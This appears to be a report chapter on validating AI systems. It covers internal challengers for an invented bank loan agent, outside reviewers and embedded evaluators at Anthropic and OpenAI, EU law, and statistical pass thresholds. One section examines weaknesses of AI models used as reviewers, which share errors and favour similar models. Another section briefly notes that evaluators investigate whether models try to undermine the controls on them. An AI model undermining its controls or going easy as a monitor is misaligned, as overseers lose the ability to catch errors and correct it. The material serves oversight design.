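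The industry's response to the draft shows where such a requirement could be weakened. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, asked what would trigger a full independent validation when a bank starts with a pilot. It also asked for confirmation that "independent parties" could include internal teams separate from those running the AI, and that periodic revalidation might not be necessary. The request about internal teams is reasonable, because few banks could have outsiders validate every system. The question about pilots matters more, because a bank could put off full validation for a long time by keeping the loan agent in a growing pilot.

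The draft guidelines listed independent review among the controls on the AI life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, the life cycle controls in the final guidelines apply from 7 October 2028, a year after the requirements on oversight and risk management systems. If independent review is still one of those controls, Singapore's banks have almost two years to prepare for it.

### Challenging the loan agent, step by step

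Suppose the imaginary bank assigns two challengers to the loan agent, a validation specialist and a former loan officer. The numbers below are invented.

They first write the agent's purpose in one sentence and ask the lending department to agree to it: "The agent applies the bank's lending rules to each application and accepts everyone who meets them." In their own document, the engineers wrote that the agent "reduces losses from bad loans". An agent could do that by refusing too many people, so the two statements call for different tests. Agreeing on the purpose first avoids a later argument about whether a wrongful refusal counts as a fault.

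Next they question the data and the assumptions. The former loan officer asks how the agent works out annual income and learns that, for applicants paid weekly, it treats four payslips as a month's pay and multiplies by twelve, which counts only 48 of the year's 52 weeks. Someone who earns $600 a week makes $31,200 a year, but the agent calculates $28,800. If the bank requires an income of $30,000, the agent wrongly refuses every weekly-paid applicant who earns between $30,000 and $32,500.

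The challengers then try to reproduce the engineers' results. The engineers reported that the agent wrongly refused 10 of 2,000 eligible applicants, or 0.5%. The challengers get the same figure from the same files, but find that the engineers left out 100 eligible applicants whose documents were poorly scanned. The agent refused 30 of them. Including all 100 applicants brings the total to 40 wrong refusals in 2,100, or 1.9%, almost four times the reported rate.

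Reproducing an AI agent's result rarely means getting identical answers. ASIFMA told the Singapore authority that expecting reproducible results was unrealistic even for traditional machine learning, and proposed focusing on whether others can audit the method. That would not be enough for the loan agent, because an applicant whose loan depends on which run the bank used has a fair complaint, even if the overall error rate holds steady. The challengers can run each file five times and count how many applicants get different decisions between runs.

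The challengers next build a short program that applies the lending rules mechanically, and a clerk types in the figures from 500 applications. The Federal Reserve suggests comparing a model with others as a practical check when its theory is hard to assess, as it is for a large language model. The agent's and the program's results differ on 30 files, which the challengers then decide by hand. They find that the agent is wrong in 18, the program is wrong in nine, and the lending rule is unclear in three. Eleven of the agent's 18 errors involve weekly pay.

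Comparing the system with its rival lets the challengers focus on the 30 files out of 500 where the two disagree, but it cannot detect cases where both make the same mistake. The challengers therefore also read 40 of the 470 files on which the systems agree, and find no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. They would need about 300 files without an error to bring that limit down to 1%.

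The challengers grade each finding by the harm it could do, preferably before they learn the planned release date. The builders respond to the findings in writing, because spoken assurances are hard to check months later.

| Finding | Grade | Builders' written answer | Challengers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent understates weekly-paid applicants' income | Serious, blocks release | Only 6% of applicants are paid weekly, so a fix can wait | Reject the answer and escalate |
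| The agent refuses people whose scans it can't read | Serious, blocks release | The agent now asks for a new scan | Rerun the 100 files, then close |
| The rule on overtime pay is unclear | Moderate, fix within 30 days | Engineers can't decide lending policy | Pass to the head of lending policy |
| The documentation describes an older version | Minor | Updated | Read it, then close |

The builders' answer on weekly pay is accurate, but it omits the number of people affected. Six per cent of 200,000 applications is 12,000 a year. If one in twenty of those applicants has an income in the affected range, the agent will wrongly refuse 600 people a year. The challengers record this beside the builders' answer and send both to the approver, who decides between them and records why.

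The challengers close a finding only after rerunning the test that exposed the fault, not on a promise to fix it. They also run some of the older tests, because a change to how the agent reads payslips may break something that used to work. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the value-at-risk model on the understanding that the office would automate the spreadsheets, but the office never finished doing so.

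### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A bank can follow all these steps with a reviewer who privately thinks the agent is fine and challenges it only as a formality. Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether appointing someone to disagree helps.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies on two ways of building disagreement into a decision. A devil's advocate attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Schwenk compared both with giving people only an expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, which suggests that appointing a critic is better than having none. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

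In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that contained an appointed devil's advocate. The other members either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position they were arguing, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. Even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse, which suggests that the role itself weakens the effect. People may feel less need to rethink when they know that objecting is someone's job. In a companion study that year, an appointed advocate tended to make people think up more reasons for the view they already held.

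These were short laboratory exercises, and the 2001 experiments measured people's thinking rather than whether an organisation avoided a disaster. A validator also differs from a devil's advocate, because a validator brings evidence and doesn't have to oppose the release. Still, the findings give the bank a reason to look for people with real doubts. If an experienced loan officer has been complaining about the agent for months, that officer should be on the review. The bank should also be wary of having the same validator routinely object to everything, since the builders will learn to ignore the objections.

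### Whether an AI can be the challenger

A second AI system could recheck all 200,000 of the loan agent's decisions, whereas people could check only a sample. Its review also wouldn't be influenced by a bonus or the fear of offending a colleague, but it might not notice the agent's mistakes.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues tested this indirectly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewing model from another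 supplier therefore gives a bank less independence than it might expect.

Shared errors also affect how models judge one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' capability. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

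A model may also favour its own work, though this preference is partly justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the problem. This matters for the loan agent because a challenger is there only to find the cases where the agent is wrong.

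Much of a challenge also depends on judgement, where there are no set answers to check against. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results are more relevant to parts of the review such as deciding whether the engineers have understood the agent's purpose, or how serious a finding is, than to checking payslips against lending rules, where there is usually a right answer.

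An AI reviewer's independence depends on who controls it. If the loan agent's engineers can edit the reviewer's instructions, they can keep rewording them until the objections stop. Builders can also ignore an AI reviewer's report without having to face anyone, so a named person has to adopt its findings, defend them and escalate them.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, the bank should also measure how many of the loan agent's errors the reviewer catches. Wrong refusals that loan officers have already found among the agent's past decisions make a better test than faults planted in files, because people plant the faults they can think of, which may not be the ones that two AI systems share. If the reviewer catches 95% of the planted faults and 60% of the agent's real ones, the bank should plan on it catching 60%, and have people keep reading a random sample of the refusals that the reviewer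 passed.

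## Independent challenge by outside reviewers

The two challengers who reviewed the loan agent work for the bank, so their next promotion may depend on someone who wants the agent released. An outside reviewer has no career at the bank to protect. Refused applicants, investors and journalists are also more likely to believe an outsider than the bank's own staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for letting outsiders test its models: outside testers check safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more visible.

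The reviewed firm often chooses the outside reviewer, pays the fee and decides what the reviewer may see. A reviewer who finds many problems may lose next year's contract to one who finds fewer. A small consultancy may risk a quarter of its income by objecting, so it can have more to lose than an employee who risks a promotion.

### Six design choices

The independence of an outside review depends mostly on six choices, shown here for the bank.

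| Choice | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The lending department picks a firm it likes | A regulator or industry body assigns one |
| Who pays | The bank pays and can drop the reviewer next year | Several banks pay into a common fund |
| What access the reviewer gets | A demonstration and a written summary | The exact version due for release, the refused files, earlier test results and the engineers |
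| Who may publish | The bank, if it likes the result | The reviewer, on a date fixed before the review starts |
| Who may redact | The bank removes whatever it calls confidential | The bank removes only listed kinds of information, and the reviewer may say whether the gaps matter |
| Who settles disputes | The head of lending | Board members with no part in the release |

Getting one term of an outside review right can't make up for getting another wrong. A reviewer with full access but no right to publish can help the bank but not the public. A reviewer who works for free may still judge the bank too leniently to avoid losing access.

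When reviewers get access also matters, especially for the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and because the risk also depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that testing the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

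### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on selecting and paying reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the regulator, in which 233 factories moved to new audit rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

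Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could no longer reward a convenient report. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the improvement came from the rules rather than from more honest auditors.

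The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This fall is modest compared with the differences between factories, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show precisely how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might work better together. Suppose an auditor gains *B* from a false report, mostly through the prospect of another contract. Someone repeats the measurement with probability *q*, and an auditor caught lying loses *L*. The auditor does better by being honest only if *qL* is greater than *B*. If the next contract is worth $50,000 and the chance of a repeat is one in five, the penalty has to exceed $250,000, which few auditors could pay. Random assignment brings *B* close to zero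 because the factory no longer awards the next contract, so a small penalty is enough.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat rules would suit the loan agent well. Several banks could pay into a shared fund that assigns reviewers at random. A second reviewer could then redo a fifth of the decisions by hand, since most files have a right answer under the lending rules.

The most capable models are harder to audit. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a smokestack reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that either of them went easy on the company. Random assignment also needs several interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can evaluate these models.

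Enforcement differs as well. Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory after a bad report. A bad report on an AI model may embarrass the company, but it changes little unless someone has the power to delay the release or require a fix.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers because it lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything itself. On the 737 MAX, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported to Boeing managers.

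Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight control system called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes the pressure on these employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. The certification assumptions gave pilots about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result.

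Delegation was not the only cause. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own engineers on other Boeing safety questions, and aviation became very safe over decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work. An AI regulator that relied on a laboratory's own testers would need similar protections, including a way for testers to report a bad result without going through the managers who want the release.

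### Anthropic's rules and METR's access

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review at any time.

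The rules on who may review are stricter. The reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them.

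Under the policy, reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, nearly always in full. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. The timing is a weakness, because Anthropic can approve its report before the comments arrive. The company says it will try to work toward finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust finish theirs.

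Anthropic has gone beyond the mandatory minimum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For one review, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

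In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators published their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the work took place before the October announcement.

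In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research, though the policy adds further conditions. Because Anthropic decides whether a model is "highly capable", an outside evaluator who disagrees cannot trigger a mandatory review, although the Trust could request one.

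Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Anthropic's conflict rules cover family, partners and housemates but not ordinary friendships. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

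### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI loosened its terms for outside evaluators during 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

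Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

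Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected internal tests and safety documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

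If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. It has authority over the company but is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication delays. A cooling-off period is a gap between assessing a company and working for it, so that an assessor can't go straight from writing a mild report to a job there. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix findings first. This keeps attackers from reading about a fault before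 it is fixed, but without a fixed limit, a delay could last until the model was obsolete.

Some terms restrict publication more tightly. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might learn nothing about the unreleased model it examines. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

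Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

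On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could make this complaint because it had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions. Laboratories give up little confidentiality by granting that right, and it should be a minimum condition for any outside review.

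### When EU law requires an outsider

The EU's AI Act has the providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Before doing so, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including credit, employment and policing, the provider does this itself. If the bank built the loan agent, it would check its own quality management and technical documents and then sign a declaration that the agent complies, and the Act would not require a review by anyone outside the bank.

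The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or, where the European Commission has adopted them, equivalent specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the standards are still incomplete when the rules take effect, providers of biometric systems may have to use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

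AI inside a regulated product generally goes through that product's own assessment procedure. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer, for example, usually needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's medical device rules.

According to the Act, existing certifiers mostly have experience in product safety, where the risks are different. The Act therefore limits outside assessment at first, and the Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess. But a company can normally choose which one assesses it, and it pays the fee, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules.

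Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the most capable of these models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or no riskier than, one already shown to be safe. They may also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after an open call lasting 20 working days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. After release, they should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model to help find problems.

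### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

Outside review costs money and can delay a release. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. If two reviewers spent a month on the loan agent and charged $80,000, the review would cost 40 cents per decision in the first year. A small company with a few hundred users would find the same bill much harder to justify.

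Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a model's training can help competitors and details of an unfixed weakness can help attackers. Reviewers can handle much of this by seeing everything, publishing their conclusions and explaining what they had to leave out. But the more a company redacts, the more readers have to rely on the reviewer's judgement. When most of the important evidence is missing, as in METR's November report, the main reason to believe the result is the reviewer's independence.

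The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the same evaluator, METR, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of reviewers further, because many people who understand these models have worked at an AI laboratory or have friends at one.

More money may help outside review. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has its own interest in a reassuring result.

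Some review work doesn't need rare expertise. Anthropic plans to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it followed its policy's main procedures, without judging whether the models are safe. At the bank, an ordinary auditor could confirm that the version the reviewers tested is the version now in use. The specialists could then focus on questions an auditor can't answer, such as whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous fault.

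## Acceptance thresholds: fixing the pass mark before the test

The challengers found that the loan agent wrongly refused 1.9% of eligible applicants. Whether that is too many depends on the acceptance threshold, the pass mark that someone should have written down before the test. Suppose nobody did, and the engineers fix the worst faults, test again and get 0.4%. They have worked on the agent for a year, the lending department has announced a launch date, and the bank's loan officers may do no better. Most of the people deciding on release could find a sensible reason to accept 0.4%, and they could have found one for 0.6% too.

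Medical trials provide some evidence of how much this freedom matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main one. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care had also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help.

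The bank has to fix the method of measurement along with the pass mark. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan's investment office got back under its risk limit by switching to a model that gave a lower estimate, although its positions had not shrunk.

### Six parts of a usable threshold

"The agent must be accurate" is not a threshold, because any result could meet it. A usable one has six parts.

| Part | The loan agent's threshold | What can happen without it |
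|---|---|---|
| Harm measured | Refusing someone whom the bank's own lending rules accept | The team counts only refusals that led to a complaint |
| Maximum rate | 1 in 1,000 applications, or 200 people a year | The rate in the test becomes the acceptable rate |
| Confidence level | 95% | The team treats 100 files without an error as proof |
| Population and subgroups | All consumer loan applications, with separate results for five groups, including people paid weekly | A good average hides a group that the agent treats badly |
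| Test data | Random files from the past year that the engineers have not seen, including poor scans | The team drops the awkward files |
| Near misses | One wrong refusal leads to a second stage on new files, and two fail the version | The team argues about the result after seeing it |

The maximum rate of wrong refusals should be based on the harm they cause, not on the agent's current performance. 200 wrong refusals a year cost applicants about $540,000 in extra interest, or about $2,700 each. The risk department can weigh that figure against the cost of a stricter limit and propose a maximum rate, which the approver can sign before testing starts. The engineers should have a say, because they may know that a limit is unreachable, but they should not make the final decision.

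The rate also needs a stated denominator. If 60% of the 200,000 applicants are eligible, 200 wrong refusals are 1 in 1,000 applications but 1 in 600 eligible applicants. A team that can choose the denominator after the test is likely to choose the one that gives the lower error rate.

The test also needs correct answers to compare the agent with. If loan officers misapply the rules in one file in 200, they are wrong five times as often as the agent is allowed to be. Two officers should therefore decide each file they review separately, with a third settling any disagreement. They can skip most of the files that the agent accepted, because an acceptance can't be a wrong refusal. If the agent refuses 40% of applicants, a test on 3,000 files leaves about 1,200 refusals to check. The bank should mix in some accepted files so that the officers can't guess the agent's answer.

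### How many files the bank has to test

Suppose the agent's true rate of serious errors is *p*. The chance that it handles one random file without a serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles *n* files without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank wants an agent at the limit to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level *C*, that chance should be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

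Taking logarithms gives the number of files the bank needs if it sees no failures:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.001 and *C* at 95%, *n* is 2,995 after rounding up. For 99% confidence, it is 4,603.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 files. Conversely, if *n* files are tested without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The challengers used this rule to get their figure of about 300 files for a 1% limit.

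The formula assumes that the test files resemble the applications the agent will get, and that errors in different files are unrelated. The loan agent's errors probably cluster by employer. In the extreme case, where it gets all of an employer's files right or all of them wrong, 2,995 files from 300 employers provide only as much evidence as 300 independent files. Repeated runs of the same file don't count as separate test cases either.

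### Near misses, subgroups and repeated attempts

A test that allows no failures is harsh, because even a very good agent will occasionally make a mistake. If the bank allows one, it must count the chance of seeing exactly one failure as well as the chance of seeing none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 4,740 files.

If a team plans for no failures in 2,995 files, finds one, and then extends the test to 4,740 files to claim the larger test's result, the agent has had two ways to pass. The chance that an agent at the limit passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The bank can allow a second stage if it plans it before testing starts. For example, the agent could pass by making no wrong refusals in 3,500 files, or by making exactly one and then handling another 1,700 new files without any. An agent at the limit would then have just under a 5% chance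 of passing overall.

Testing subgroups adds far more files. To show that the agent meets the same limit for each of five groups, the bank needs 2,995 files from each, or 14,975 in all. A random sample won't supply them evenly. Only 6% of applicants are paid weekly, so 2,995 random files would include about 180 of theirs, and if none had an error, the bank could conclude only that the group's error rate is below about 1.7%. The bank would have to sample extra files from weekly-paid applicants, then weight the results so that the group doesn't count too heavily in the overall rate.

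If 14,975 files are too many, the bank can set a looser limit for subgroups. At 1 in 200, each group needs 598 files, or 2,990 in total. The bank should make this concession openly before the test, rather than discover afterwards that the sample was too small.

Repeated attempts weaken a threshold even when nobody changes it. Suppose the engineers submit five versions, all at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Validators can limit attempts and use fresh files. They can also test each version at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 files and keeps the chance of at least one pass in five attempts just under 5%.

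### Wrongly passing and wrongly failing

The two risks in a test are the chance that an unacceptable system passes and the chance that an acceptable one fails. Statisticians who study factory inspection call them the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people who usually bear them.

The 95% confidence level limits only the risk of passing an agent that falls short of the bank's requirement. An agent that wrongly refuses one applicant in 2,000 is twice as good as the bank requires, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in the 2,995-file test and failing. An agent ten times as good as required still fails 26% of the time. Testing 4,740 files and allowing one error cuts the second figure to about 8%. The extra 1,745 files therefore mostly protect the engineers from having a good agent rejected, and also protect the applicants who would benefit from having that agent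 sooner.

A system that passes a test at 95% confidence can have less than a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose validators test 100 versions on 2,995 files each. Eighty are at the limit and twenty are ten times better. About four of the eighty pass by luck, along with about fifteen of the twenty, so roughly one in five of the versions that pass shouldn't have. A pass should therefore reassure the approver less when the team usually submits weaker versions.

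### Error rates too low to test

A bank can test thousands of files. For the hospital dosing tool, an acceptable rate of fatal errors might be one in 100,000 doses. By the rule of three, the hospital would then need 300,000 doses without a fatal error, which would take 6,000 years at fifty doses a year. Testing on old patient records could be faster, but pharmacists would have to check each answer, and few hospitals have that many relevant cases.

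*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software for aircraft systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. The paper also considers having several teams write the software separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Engineers could multiply the failure rates if the versions failed independently, but proving independence at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

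Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A system that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing, if engineers know nothing else about it. They accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, adds some confidence, but thought it far too little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

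Both arguments concern failures that occur by chance. An attacker searches for the rare input that works, so a random sample shows even less about deliberate abuse.

The hospital would do better to reduce how reliable the AI needs to be. A short, separate program could block any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight, and engineers can check such a program almost completely. If the program stops 99 of every 100 fatal errors, an AI that makes one such error in 1,000 doses meets the overall limit. About 3,000 test cases can support the 1 in 1,000 error rate, but the hospital also needs good evidence that the program stops 99% of those errors.

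### What EU law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. They must test before putting the system on the market or into use, and during development where appropriate. For the loan agent, this duty applies from December 2027.

The word "probabilistic" suggests that a provider can't simply count errors and ignore the sample size. But the Act lets the provider choose the metric, the limit and the confidence level. A bank that set its limit at one wrong refusal in 20 before testing would have met the requirement to define it in advance. To object, an authority would have to argue that the limit was unsuitable for deciding who gets a loan.

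Providers must also keep signed and dated test reports and a record of the metrics they used. An inspector could compare the dates of the reports with the date the threshold was set. But a bank that builds its own credit system also assesses its own compliance, so an inspector might not look until applicants had complained.

### OpenAI's tiers

The loan agent's threshold limits how often it makes a mistake, whereas a laboratory's capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The sample-size formulas are little help with capability thresholds, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

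OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts several kinds of dangerous ability into three tiers. In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 means helping a novice make a known threat, and Tier 3 includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It sets no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better.

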